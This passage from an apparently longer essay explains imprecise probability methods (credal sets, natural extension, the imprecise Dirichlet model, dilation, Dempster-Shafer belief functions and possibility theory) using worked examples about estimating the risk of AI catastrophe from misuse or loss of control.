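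Now suppose the assessor gives "either" bounds of 0.02 and 0.30 instead. Some distributions satisfy all the bounds, such as one with 0.03 for misuse and 0.05 for loss of control, so there is no sure loss. But the assessor is already willing to pay 1 cent for the misuse ticket and 2 cents for the loss-of-control ticket, which together pay exactly what a ticket on "either" pays. It is inconsistent to offer 3 cents for the pair but only 2 cents for the "either" ticket. The selling prices are also inconsistent, because the assessor would sell the pair for 15 cents but asks 30 for the "either" ticket.

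Bounds are coherent if each of them is already as tight as the others imply. The repair, known as natural extension, takes the minimum and maximum over all distributions that satisfy every stated bound:

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated bounds | 0.01–0.05 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.02–0.30 |
| After natural extension | 0.01–0.05 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.03–0.15 |

The narrower range follows entirely from what the assessor had already accepted. Natural extension cannot repair bounds that lead to a sure loss, because no probability distribution satisfies all of them and so there is no minimum to take. The assessor then has to withdraw one of the bounds.

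Natural extension also gives prices for new bets. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda describes a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. He will pay up to 4,000 euros for a prize worth nothing if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and 9,000 if it is black. The host then offers another prize, worth 2,000 euros for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. Natural extension uses the contestant's price for the first prize to work out what he should be willing to pay for the second.

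If he buys a fifth of the first prize for 800 euros, he loses 800 on green and gains 200 on red or 1,000 on black. If he buys the new prize for 2,800, his results on green and red are the same, but he gains 1,200 on black. He should therefore be willing to pay 2,800, and his earlier prices don't commit him to paying more.

Like the Dutch book argument for single probabilities, these tests check only whether a person's figures are consistent with each other. Miranda treats whether the bounds fit the evidence as a separate question, and says that this question is the reason for allowing imprecision.

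### Updating the whole set

When new evidence arrives, the generalized Bayes rule updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' theorem and takes the smallest and largest results as the new bounds. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) defines these bounds for an event *A* as the minimum and maximum of *p*(*A* and *B*)/*p*(*B*) over the set, where *B* is the new evidence.

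If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of *r* in favour of catastrophe, a member who started at *p* moves to

*p*′ = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

If the evidence is twice as likely with a catastrophe as without one, the member that assigns catastrophe a probability of 0.001 moves to 0.002/1.001, or about 0.002. The member at 0.25 moves to 0.5/1.25, or 0.40. Every other member ends up in between, so the new bounds are about 0.002 and 0.40.

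| Likelihood ratio *r* | Starting from 0.001–0.25 | Starting from 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.0005–0.14 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 0.002–0.40 | 0–1 |
| 1,024 (ten doublings) | 0.51–0.997 | 0–1 |

The gap between the bounds grew from 0.249 to 0.398, although every member was updated on the same evidence with the same likelihood ratio. The higher member's odds are still 333 times the lower member's. Enough evidence would bring their probabilities together, and after twenty doublings of the odds both bounds would exceed 0.999, but evidence about AI has rarely been that one-sided.

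The distributions in the set may also give different likelihoods to the same evidence, as the two camps do when a new model finds many security flaws. Suppose the discovery is twice as likely with a catastrophe as without one under the distribution that starts at 0.25, but half as likely under the distribution that starts at 0.001. The probabilities of catastrophe then move to 0.40 and 0.0005, and the range widens at both ends.

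### Bounds that never move

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. A member who starts at 0 stays at 0, and a member who starts at 1 stays at 1. Excluding them doesn't help, because every other probability after the evidence has a starting probability that leads to it. After ten doublings, for example, a member who started at 1/1,025 is at 1/2, and members who started much lower are still near 0. The set therefore covers the same range as before. Gong and Meng conclude that the generalized Bayes rule cannot learn without prior information, however strong the data.

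This is awkward for anyone who wants to start from complete ignorance and learn from evidence. Walley was not troubled by it. He thought that vacuous bounds trivially describe a trivial state of knowledge, and that nearly vacuous bounds can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that it is never rational to be in the vacuous state. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* suggests that the problem extends beyond the vacuous case, which makes it harder to dismiss.

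Another proposal is to remove distributions that gave the evidence a low probability. Suppose we drop every distribution that gave the evidence less than a tenth of the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave it. After ten doublings, this removes every distribution that initially gave catastrophe a probability below about 0.1, and the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.99. After evidence that is only twice as likely under catastrophe, it removes none, and the bounds stay at 0 and 1. The cut-off of a tenth is arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the approach still needs work.

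*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews methods that need no prior. They start from complete ignorance about a quantity and draw conclusions directly from data, with guaranteed limits on how often those conclusions mislead. They usually need a statistical model that connects the data to the quantity, and no accepted model of this kind exists for AI catastrophe.

### An event never seen in *n* trials

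The imprecise Dirichlet model starts with vacuous bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of each possible next observation, yet these bounds narrow as observations accumulate. Walley introduced it in 1996 with the problem of predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown.

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains how it works. Each distribution in the starting set acts like *s* imaginary observations, of which a share *t* were the event in question. After *n* real observations that include the event *a* times, that distribution gives the event a probability of

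(*a* + *st*) / (*n* + *s*)

on the next trial. The assessor fixes *s* but lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1, so the bounds are *a*/(*n* + *s*) and (*a* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*). Before any marbles are drawn, they are 0 and 1. In Walley's example, six draws produce one red marble. As Lee calculates for *s* = 2, the bounds for red on the next draw are then 0.125 and 0.375.

The model avoids inertia because each of its distributions carries the weight of only *s* observations, so real data soon outweigh it. If *s* could grow without limit, some distributions would outweigh the data however much there were, and the bounds would return to 0 and 1. With *s* close to 0, both bounds would nearly equal the observed frequency, and an event that nobody had seen would get a probability close to 0. Bernard recommends setting *s* to 1 or 2. In one common type of test on yes-or-no data, *s* = 1 is enough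 for the bounds to contain the results of all the standard Bayesian and frequentist methods that he compares.

The imprecise Dirichlet model also avoids the partition problem, in which the probability of a catastrophe depends on how the possible outcomes are listed. A Bayesian rule that goes back to Laplace adds one imaginary observation for every outcome on the list. After 70 years without a catastrophe, it gives next year a probability of 1/72, or 0.014, if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". If the list has nine kinds of catastrophe and one harmless outcome, it gives 9/80, or 0.11. The imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2 gives 0 to 0.028 for both lists. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that, despite the problem of inertia, some imprecise methods do better than single probabilities on coherence, on learning and on giving the same answer however the outcomes are presented.

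For an event that has never happened, *a* is 0, so the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is

*s* / (*n* + *s*).

To apply this to AI, an assessor has to decide which past years count as trials. Counting from the 1956 workshop that founded the field gives *n* = 70 and, with *s* = 2, an upper probability of 2/72, or 0.028, for the coming year. Someone who counts only the years since GPT-4 appeared in 2023 has *n* = 3 and gets 2/5, or 0.4. A pessimist who believes all the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet has *n* = 0 and gets 1.

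This is the reference class problem again. Using a record of 3 years instead of 70 multiplies the upper probability by 14, whereas changing *s* from 1 to 2 at most doubles it. After three quiet years, counting in months instead of years raises the upper probability for the coming year only from 0.40 to 0.43.

The model also assumes that the order of the observations is irrelevant. This is plausible for marbles from a well-shaken bag but not for AI, because AI systems become more capable each year. The upper probability of 0.028 therefore depends on assuming that 1960 and 2026 were equally dangerous. The lower probability stays at 0 until a catastrophe happens, so before then the model can put an upper limit on the risk but cannot show that the risk is above zero.

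### When learning widens the bounds

Evidence that is twice as likely with a catastrophe as without one widens the range of 0.001–0.25, but the opposite evidence narrows it. In dilation, the bounds widen whatever a person learns.

The standard example is a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. A friend picks a statement you know nothing about. She paints over a fair coin so you can't see which side is heads, then writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She tosses the coin and it lands with the statement facing up. What is the probability that it landed heads?

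Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2. If a committee member gives the statement a probability of *x*, their probability that the coin lands heads with the statement facing up is *x*/2, because this happens only if the statement is true and the toss comes up heads. The statement faces up half the time whether or not it is true, so the member's new probability of heads is (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x*. Since you know nothing about the statement, *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the probability of heads. If the denial had landed facing up, the new probability of heads would have been 1 − *x*, which covers the same range.

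Gong and Meng give a less contrived example. Two patients join a trial that randomly gives one of them treatment A and the other treatment B. By symmetry, the probability that the first patient improves more than the second is 1/2. Once the doctors reveal who got which treatment, the symmetry no longer holds. If we don't know which treatment is better, the bounds on that probability are then 0 and 1.

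White considers dilation a defect. Seeing the statement on the coin seems to tell you nothing about whether it landed heads, and you know before looking that your bounds for heads will be 0 and 1 whichever side you see. According to the reflection principle, if you know what you will reasonably believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. You would then have to give heads bounds of 0 and 1 before the toss, even though you know the coin is fair.

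Defenders reply that what you see is irrelevant only to a member whose *x* is exactly 1/2. A member with *x* = 0.9 moves from 1/2 to 0.9 if the statement faces up and to 0.1 if the denial does. These two values average 1/2, so this member satisfies the reflection principle, as does every other. The range is the same in both cases, but the members at its ends swap places. A group of people with precise opinions would spread out in the same way without any of them making a mistake.

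Some philosophers doubt that dilation is specific to credal sets. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether a different updating rule, or a ban on the credal sets that dilate, would prevent dilation. Changing the rule raises other problems, since Gong and Meng find that two alternatives to the generalized Bayes rule can contradict each other about dilation. They attribute this to missing information about how the events are related, such as which treatment works better, and no automatic rule can supply that information.

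The defenders' reply seems to answer the charge of irrationality, but dilation still causes problems. Good proved in 1967 that free information has a positive expected value for someone with a single probability. Dilation weakens this result for credal sets, although Bradley and Steele have argued that part of it survives. Dilation also means that the width of a range doesn't measure how much evidence the range is based on. Your bounds for the painted coin were narrow before the toss because of a symmetry, and they widened when you learned something.

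### Are the ends arbitrary too?

An assessor who cannot justify a probability of exactly 0.1 may find it just as hard to justify bounds of exactly 0.001 and 0.25, so one arbitrary number seems to have become two. Making the bounds imprecise as well requires a set of sets, then a set of those, and so on. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this an "uncertainty escalator" and thinks that people should avoid it by using a single probability. His argument assumes that a degree of belief is a betting rate, with one price for both buying and selling a bet. Levi and Walley would not accept that there must be one price.

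If the assessor puts a probability distribution over the members of the set and uses the average to make decisions, the result is again a single number, such as 0.1255. Other proposals add a level above the set without reducing it to one number. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin rate each distribution for reliability and ignore those below a threshold that depends on the situation. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* uses sets of sets, and argues that this is simpler than it looks because it matches how people are disposed to choose.

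The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical reason for using credal sets rather than a more complex model. A credal set can represent suspended judgement, which a single probability cannot, and a more complex model would make the calculations harder for little gain. Similarly, someone calculating the tides has to include the Moon's gravity but can leave out that of Venus.

A better reply comes from Walley's view that bounds can describe someone's opinion incompletely. A person who states a buying price of 0.001 commits to buying at that price or less, but may be willing to pay a little more on reflection. An assessor who can't decide whether the upper bound should be 0.25 or 0.30 can therefore state 0.30, which is less informative but safe. A single probability can't be adjusted safely in either direction, because raising it for catastrophe lowers it for no catastrophe.

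This settles the worry about decimal places, but for AI the bounds are uncertain by much more than that. The figures 0.001 and 0.25 are the medians of two groups, so up to half the sceptics may have started lower and up to half the concerned experts higher. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% is far outside the range. If the committee includes him and a sceptic at 0.01%, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.9999, and evidence that is twice as likely under catastrophe as under no catastrophe moves them only to 0.0002 and 0.99995. An assessor who wants a more useful range has to argue that the evidence rules out these people's distributions, and the two camps disagree about whether it does.

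## Belief functions: weighing evidence for and against

An assessor using belief functions starts from the evidence instead of a set of probability distributions. The assessor gives each piece of evidence a weight and combines the weights from different sources by a fixed rule.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Let Θ be the list of all possible outcomes, exactly one of which is true. A mass function *m* gives each set of outcomes a weight from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1, and the empty set, which contains no outcomes, gets 0. The belief in an event *A* and its plausibility are then

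Bel(*A*) = Σ *m*(*B*) over every set *B* that lies inside *A*,

Pl(*A*) = Σ *m*(*B*) over every set *B* that overlaps *A*.

In the running example, the masses are 0.02 on catastrophe, 0.58 on no catastrophe and 0.40 on the set that contains both. The belief and plausibility sums give catastrophe a belief of 0.02 and a plausibility of 0.42, and no catastrophe a belief of 0.58 and a plausibility of 0.98. An event's plausibility is always 1 minus the belief in its opposite. The two beliefs add up to only 0.60 because 0.40 of the mass is uncommitted.

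An analyst can also assign mass to sets of intermediate size. Suppose half of the 0.02 comes from evidence for loss of control and half from evidence for a catastrophe that could be either misuse or loss of control.

| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0 | 0.41 |
| Loss of control | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Either | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| No catastrophe | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The belief in "either" is greater than the sum of the beliefs in its two parts, which can't happen with a single probability. Splitting catastrophe into two kinds also leaves the figures for catastrophe as a whole at 0.02 and 0.42, so the partition problem does not arise.

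### Witnesses and coded messages

Arthur Dempster published the underlying mathematics in the late 1960s. He was working on an idea of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wanted to derive probabilities for an unknown quantity from data without a prior. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls studying Dempster's papers as a doctoral student in 1971 and seeing in them a way to handle evidence of any kind. He set out this approach in a book in 1976.

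Dempster's construction takes a set of possibilities whose probabilities are known and maps each one to a set of outcomes. The probability of each possibility becomes mass on the set it maps to. Shafer's usual illustration is a witness called Betty, who tells him that a tree fell on his car. In his experience, 90% of witnesses like her are reliable. If Betty is reliable, a tree fell, but if she isn't, a tree may or may not have fallen, since an unreliable witness can be right by luck. So "a tree fell" gets a mass of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the set that contains both outcomes, which leaves the belief that no tree fell at 0 rather than 0.1.

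A witness can also support a set of several outcomes. Denœux's *Theory of belief functions* gives the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw the murderer leave in the dark and can say only that it was a man, but this witness is drunk 20% of the time. The set of Peter and John gets 0.8 and the set of all three gets 0.2. The belief in Peter's guilt is therefore 0 and its plausibility is 1, while for Mary they are 0 and 0.2.

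For more complicated evidence, Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) uses the analogy of a coded message. The sender knows something true about the question and picks a code at random from a list with known probabilities. The receiver doesn't know which code was picked, so tries them all. Suppose a code with probability 0.02 decodes the message as "there will be a catastrophe", one with probability 0.58 decodes it as "there will be none", and one with probability 0.40 gives a message that leaves both open. These probabilities are the masses in the running example. Real evidence rarely arrives like this, so the assessor has to judge that the evidence is about as strong as such a message.

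The frequency in Betty's case describes witnesses, not falling trees. Shafer points out that none of the earlier witnesses had told him that a tree had fallen on his car. This makes the method attractive for unprecedented events, because an assessor with no record of AI catastrophes might still have a record of how often a certain kind of argument or experiment has proved sound. But someone still has to choose which past arguments count as similar, so the reference class problem now applies to the evidence instead of the event.

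### Dempster's rule, step by step

Suppose a second source, also invented, puts 0.30 on catastrophe, 0.10 on no catastrophe and 0.60 on the set of both. The assessor combines the two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning each product to the intersection of the two sets involved.

| | Second: catastrophe (0.30) | Second: none (0.10) | Second: uncommitted (0.60) |
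|---|---|---|---|
| First: catastrophe (0.02) | catastrophe, 0.006 | conflict, 0.002 | catastrophe, 0.012 |
| First: none (0.58) | conflict, 0.174 | none, 0.058 | none, 0.348 |
| First: uncommitted (0.40) | catastrophe, 0.120 | none, 0.040 | uncommitted, 0.240 |

"Catastrophe" and "none" have no outcome in common, so two of the products land on the empty set. Their sum, 0.176, is the conflict *K*. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − *K*:

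*m*₁₂(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) / (1 − *K*), over all *B* and *C* whose overlap is exactly *A*.

The products for catastrophe add up to 0.138, those for no catastrophe to 0.446, and 0.240 stays uncommitted. Dividing each by their total, 0.824, gives 0.17, 0.54 and 0.29. Catastrophe now has a belief of 0.17 and a plausibility of 0.46, and less mass is uncommitted than in either source alone.

An assessor can combine sources in any order and get the same result, and adding a vacuous source doesn't change it. If one source is an ordinary probability distribution and the other puts all its mass on a single event, the rule reduces to Bayesian conditioning on that event. Another special case is a formula that George Hooper, an English bishop, published in 1699. If two independent witnesses with reliabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ report the same thing, the belief in it is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), so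 the belief is 0.99 if both witnesses are as reliable as Betty.

In Shafer's account, dividing by 1 − *K* is ordinary conditioning on the fact that the two witnesses cannot both be reliable. Suppose Sally, who is 80% reliable, contradicts Betty by saying that no tree fell. Before either of them spoke, the probability that both were reliable was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The contradiction rules out that case and leaves three others: only Betty is reliable (0.18), only Sally is (0.08), or neither is (0.02). Dividing these by their total, 1 − *K* = 0.28, gives 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The division is sound as long as the reason for the contradiction would not itself mislead the listener.

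### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, devised the best-known objection to the rule in 1979. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The products for conflicting diagnoses are 0.9801 for meningitis with concussion and 0.0099 for each of the two pairings of a tumour with another disease, so *K* is 0.9999. The only remaining product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for the tumour. Dividing it by 1 − *K*, which is also 0.0001, gives 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

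The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a one-in-a-million chance. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a generalised version in which the answer also does not depend on the numbers the sources give.

Several repairs reassign the conflict. Ronald Yager's rule moves all of it to the full list of diseases, as if the doctors had said nothing. Dubois and Prade's rule assumes that at least one doctor is right and moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that clashed, so the 0.9801 supports "meningitis or concussion".

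Discounting keeps Dempster's rule but changes its inputs. If a source has reliability *α*, the assessor multiplies its masses by *α* and moves the remaining 1 − *α* to the full list. At a reliability of 99%, the first doctor's masses become 0.9801 for meningitis, 0.0099 for a tumour and 0.01 for the full list.

| | Where the conflict goes | Tumour: belief to plausibility | Meningitis: belief to plausibility |
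|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | discarded, the rest rescaled | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 |
| Yager | full list | 0.0001 to 1 | 0 to 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | union of the clashing sets | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Dempster, doctors 99% reliable | discarded, the rest rescaled | 0.015 to 0.020 | 0.490 to 0.495 |

Concussion has the same figures as meningitis. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty, but it makes a tumour fully plausible, even though the one thing the doctors agree on is that a tumour is unlikely. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* uses a milder version of the example, with 0.9 and 0.1, and finds Dubois and Prade's result more informative.

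With both alternatives, the result depends on the order in which the assessor combines the sources. Suppose a third doctor agrees with the first. Under Yager's rule, if the assessor combines the two doctors who disagree and then adds the third, the belief in meningitis is 0.99. If the assessor combines the two who agree and then adds the dissenter, it is 0. An assessor can avoid this problem by keeping all the raw products and reassigning the conflicting mass only after including every source, but then a single dissenter who gives meningitis no mass keeps the belief in it at 0.

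### Are the inputs at fault?

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the way Zadeh set up the example. By giving concussion a mass of exactly 0, the first doctor declares it impossible, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both doctors are infallible, a tumour is the only disease left, however unlikely it seemed. A Bayesian who multiplied the same figures would reach the same conclusion.

Rolf Haenni made this argument in 2005, and R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for belief functions, builds on it. The guide treats the first doctor as choosing only between meningitis and a tumour, and the second only between concussion and a tumour. The patient then has whatever disease one doctor or the other has found. This gives the same masses as Dubois and Prade's rule, with 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion".

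The last row of the table supports the defence. Giving each doctor a 1% chance of being unreliable lowers the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.015, and even a 0.1% chance lowers it to 0.057. The paradox arises only when the doctors are treated as infallible, and nobody should model a doctor or a forecaster that way.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects this solution, arguing that no theory tells an assessor beforehand when to trust the rule's output, and that discounting must not become a patch for results that look wrong. It is fair to demand that assessors fix the reliabilities before looking at the conflict. But this is a weaker objection to the rule itself, since an assessor who admits some doubt about every source from the start never meets the paradox in its extreme form.

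*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) proposes a test for when evidence can be combined. It uses a table with a row for each patient and a column for each source, where each entry lists the diseases that the source considers possible for that patient. Two sources are combinable only if some table matches both sets of masses and the two entries in every row share at least one disease. No such table exists for the two doctors, because 99% of the entries in the first column would list only meningitis, which no entry in the second column includes.

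The test is so strict that two forecasters with different precise probabilities for the same catastrophe always fail it. For example, if one source gives two incompatible outcomes 2/3 and 1/3, and another gives them 1/3 and 2/3, at most two thirds of the rows can match, so the sources fail. The two sources in the running example pass because both left enough mass uncommitted.

A softer option is to combine the sources anyway but report *K* next to the result. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) recommends showing *K* to users as a warning of bad data, disagreement between experts or an error in the model. But *K* also tends to grow as sources accumulate, which Shafer expects in any large analysis, so no fixed value of *K* can serve as the threshold for a warning.

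### Mass on the empty set

In the Belgian researcher Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, the assessor skips the division by 1 − *K* and leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set. Combining the opinions of Zadeh's doctors then gives 0.0001 to a tumour and 0.9999 to the empty set. Since the empty set contains none of the listed diseases, Smets read mass on it as a sign that the patient may have something else. Under this open-world reading, an assessor who finds a large conflict should look for a missing outcome.

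Smets presented his model as a theory in its own right, without deriving its masses from an underlying probability space as Dempster had. He doubted that either Dempster or Shafer would recognise his own model in what people call Dempster–Shafer theory. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, later justified the unnormalized rule by the principle of least commitment, under which a reasoner believes no more than the evidence requires.

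Shafer denies that his version assumes a complete list. Anyone who worries about a missing disease can add "some other disease" to the list. He notes that no division is then needed if none of the evidence counts against that entry. In Zadeh's example, the first doctor's 0.99 would support "meningitis or something else", and the second's would support "concussion or something else". These sets overlap in "something else", which receives 0.9999, exactly the mass that Smets leaves on the empty set. The two versions therefore agree whenever the assessor thinks of the extra entry in advance, but Smets's version also works if the assessor does not.

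The open-world reading makes sense for a list of specific causes. If two analysts disagree sharply over whether misuse or loss of control will cause a catastrophe, their disagreement is a reason to look for a third mechanism. The open-world reading doesn't fit the conflict of 0.176 in the running example, because "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" cover every possibility, so at least one source must be wrong.

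### The probability of a proof

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probabilistic reasoning and causality, argued that Bel(*A*) is the probability that the evidence proves *A*, while people want the probability that *A* is true. Suppose Betty, when unreliable, is right by luck half the time. The probability that a tree fell is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but the belief is still 0.9. The gap could be far wider for AI. A belief of 0.02 in catastrophe means that little of the evidence would establish one, so a catastrophe could still be quite likely.

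Shafer replies that the probability Pearl wants sometimes doesn't exist. The figure of 0.95 assumes that unreliable witnesses are right half the time, and nobody has data on how often they are right about fallen trees. He concedes that Pearl's objection would be "very cogent" if people had evidence for all the probabilities in such a model. So they disagree mainly about how often such evidence is available. There is hardly any for an AI catastrophe, which favours Shafer, but it is still a mistake to read a belief of 0.02 as a small risk.

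Belief and plausibility can be treated mathematically as the bounds of a credal set, because for every belief function there is a set of probability distributions whose lower bounds equal the beliefs. But Shafer considers that set a mathematical construct with no meaning of its own when the evidence resembles Betty's, and Lohn warns that conflicting sources can invalidate this interpretation. The choice of interpretation matters when new information arrives.

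In an old puzzle, one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, each with probability 1/3. A guard knows who it will be. He is not allowed to tell Art whether Art will be executed, but he agrees to name another prisoner who will be released, and names Carl. Dempster's rule removes the 1/3 mass on Carl and rescales the rest, so Art's belief that he will be executed rises to 1/2.

An assessor with a credal set has to consider how the guard chooses. If Bob is the one to be executed, the guard has to name Carl. If it is Art, the guard can name either of the others, and names Carl with some unknown probability *q*. By Bayes' theorem,

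P(Art is executed, given that the guard names Carl) = *q* / (1 + *q*),

which is 1/3 if *q* is 1/2 and covers everything from 0 to 1/2 if *q* can be anything. Dempster's rule has returned only the top of that range. This is the answer of the committee member who sets *q* to 1, and who therefore gave the guard's actual words the highest probability.

By symmetry, Art would also have moved to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. Pearl objected that if a belief will rise whatever one learns, it should already be higher. The defence is that credal sets have a similar problem, since Art's bounds there dilate from exactly 1/3 to between 0 and 1/2 whichever name he hears. Shafer adds that the rule doesn't apply here because the guard always picks a statement that leaves Art among the possible victims, which biases the choice of information. Shafer seems right about the puzzle, but the assessor has to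 notice the bias, because it can't be seen in the masses.

### One source counted twice

Dempster's rule requires what Shafer called "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" in his 1976 book. Betty's reliability, for example, must be independent of Sally's. This assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because people who know a subject have usually learned it from the same sources. Experts on AI read the same papers, and on panels such as the 2023 collaboration they also read one another's forecasts.

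If a second expert merely repeats the first, with masses of 0.02, 0.58 and 0.40, Dempster's rule lowers the plausibility of catastrophe from 0.42 to 0.18, even though there is no new evidence. With five identical experts, it falls to 0.014. A check for high conflict will not detect this repetition, because sources that copy each other tend to agree. Here, *K* for the first two experts is only 0.023.

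The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld complained that Bayesian theory has machinery for deciding whether data are independent, whereas Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer answered that Bayesians also rely on intuition when they decide to apply their machinery to a particular case. He was right, but a Bayesian who suspects that the data overlap can include a partial correlation in the model, while Dempster's rule cannot account for one. Even statistical independence is not always enough to justify using the rule. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, identified which ways of turning observations into belief functions let the rule combine independent observations, and which of them agree with Bayes' rule.

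Shafer's remedy is to sort the evidence again until the pieces are distinct. Suppose Betty and Sally both heard about the tree from a neighbour who is 90% reliable, and each relays what she hears with 90% reliability. Either report alone supports a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Treating the two reports as independent gives 1 − 0.19², or 0.96. But the neighbour, Betty and Sally are three separate pieces of evidence. The chance that at least one of the two women relayed the story reliably is 0.99, and multiplying by the neighbour's 0.9 gives 0.89. The belief can never exceed 0.9, however many people repeat the neighbour's story.

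When the evidence can't be separated so neatly, an assessor can replace the multiplication. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by allowing any table of joint masses that adds up to each source's own masses, with the table of products as one special case. If one expert merely repeats another, the right table pairs each mass with its copy, and the combined result stays at 0.02 and 0.42. However, the assessor has to know how the sources overlap before choosing the table, and experts who have read each other's work for years can seldom say how much of their opinion they formed independently.

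## Possibility theory and how the four frameworks relate

A belief function can represent evidence both for and against a catastrophe. Possibility theory is simpler and more restrictive. The assessor assigns numbers only to individual outcomes, and the number for a set of outcomes is the largest of its members' numbers, not their sum.

### Degrees of surprise

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle developed a version of this idea between the 1940s and the 1970s. He was interested in decisions that change a situation so much that nobody can repeat them, such as launching a new kind of business. In his method, as Derbyshire (2026) explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, a person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do today. An outcome they see no obstacle to scores 0 for surprise,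 and one that seems impossible scores the maximum, say 10.

At least one outcome must have a surprise of 0, because something has to happen. A set of outcomes is as surprising as its least surprising member. If deliberate misuse of AI rates a 6 and loss of control an 8, a catastrophe of either kind rates a 6.

Derbyshire recommends Shackle's scale for risks that nobody has listed. In a 1981 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a catch-all to the list for scenarios the analyst has not thought of. But an analyst who uses probabilities must then decide how much probability to give it, and people tend to give it too little. For example, someone's estimate of their chance of being late tomorrow may be lower than the sum of their separate estimates for oversleeping, traffic and chance meetings. If a new scenario emerges and the catch-all is too small to cover it, the analyst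 has to take probability away from scenarios already on the list.

With degrees of surprise, an analyst can add any number of unsurprising outcomes without changing the surprise of the others. Credal sets and belief functions have the same advantage, because upper probabilities and plausibilities don't have to add up to 1 either. But if the analyst gives a catch-all outcome a surprise of 0, they can no longer be even slightly certain that the true outcome is one of the others on the list.

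### Eggs for breakfast

The name "theory of possibility" comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who also devised the puzzle of the two doctors. *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) starts from vague words such as "young". Things can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1. If a 28-year-old belongs to the set of young people to degree 0.7, a listener who learns only that John is young should give a possibility of 0.7 to John being 28.

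Zadeh illustrated the difference between possibility and probability with the number of eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of a given number measures how easily Hans can eat that many eggs, and the probability measures how likely he is to eat that many.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
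| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eating three eggs is fully possible but has a probability of only 0.1. So a high possibility does not imply a high probability, although an impossible event must be improbable.

Dubois and Prade point out in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* that Hans's figures measure ease, whereas Shackle's measure what a person can rule out. How easily an AI system could copy itself to other computers depends on the system, but how far an assessor can rule out a catastrophe depends on what the assessor knows. A possibility distribution for AI catastrophe has to measure what the assessor can rule out.

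### Possibility and necessity

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who work in Toulouse, turned these ideas into a full theory of uncertainty. They write π(*s*) for the possibility of an outcome *s*. A value of 1 means that nothing counts against the outcome, and 0 means that it is impossible. At least one outcome must have a possibility of 1. For an event *A*,

Π(*A*) = max π(*s*), over all *s* in *A*,

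N(*A*) = 1 − Π(not *A*).

Π(*A*) is the possibility of event *A* and N(*A*) is its necessity. Suppose an assessor assigns a possibility of 1 to the absence of catastrophe, 0.3 to a catastrophe from misuse and 0.2 to one from loss of control. A catastrophe of either kind then has a possibility of 0.3 and a necessity of 0, while the absence of catastrophe has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.7.

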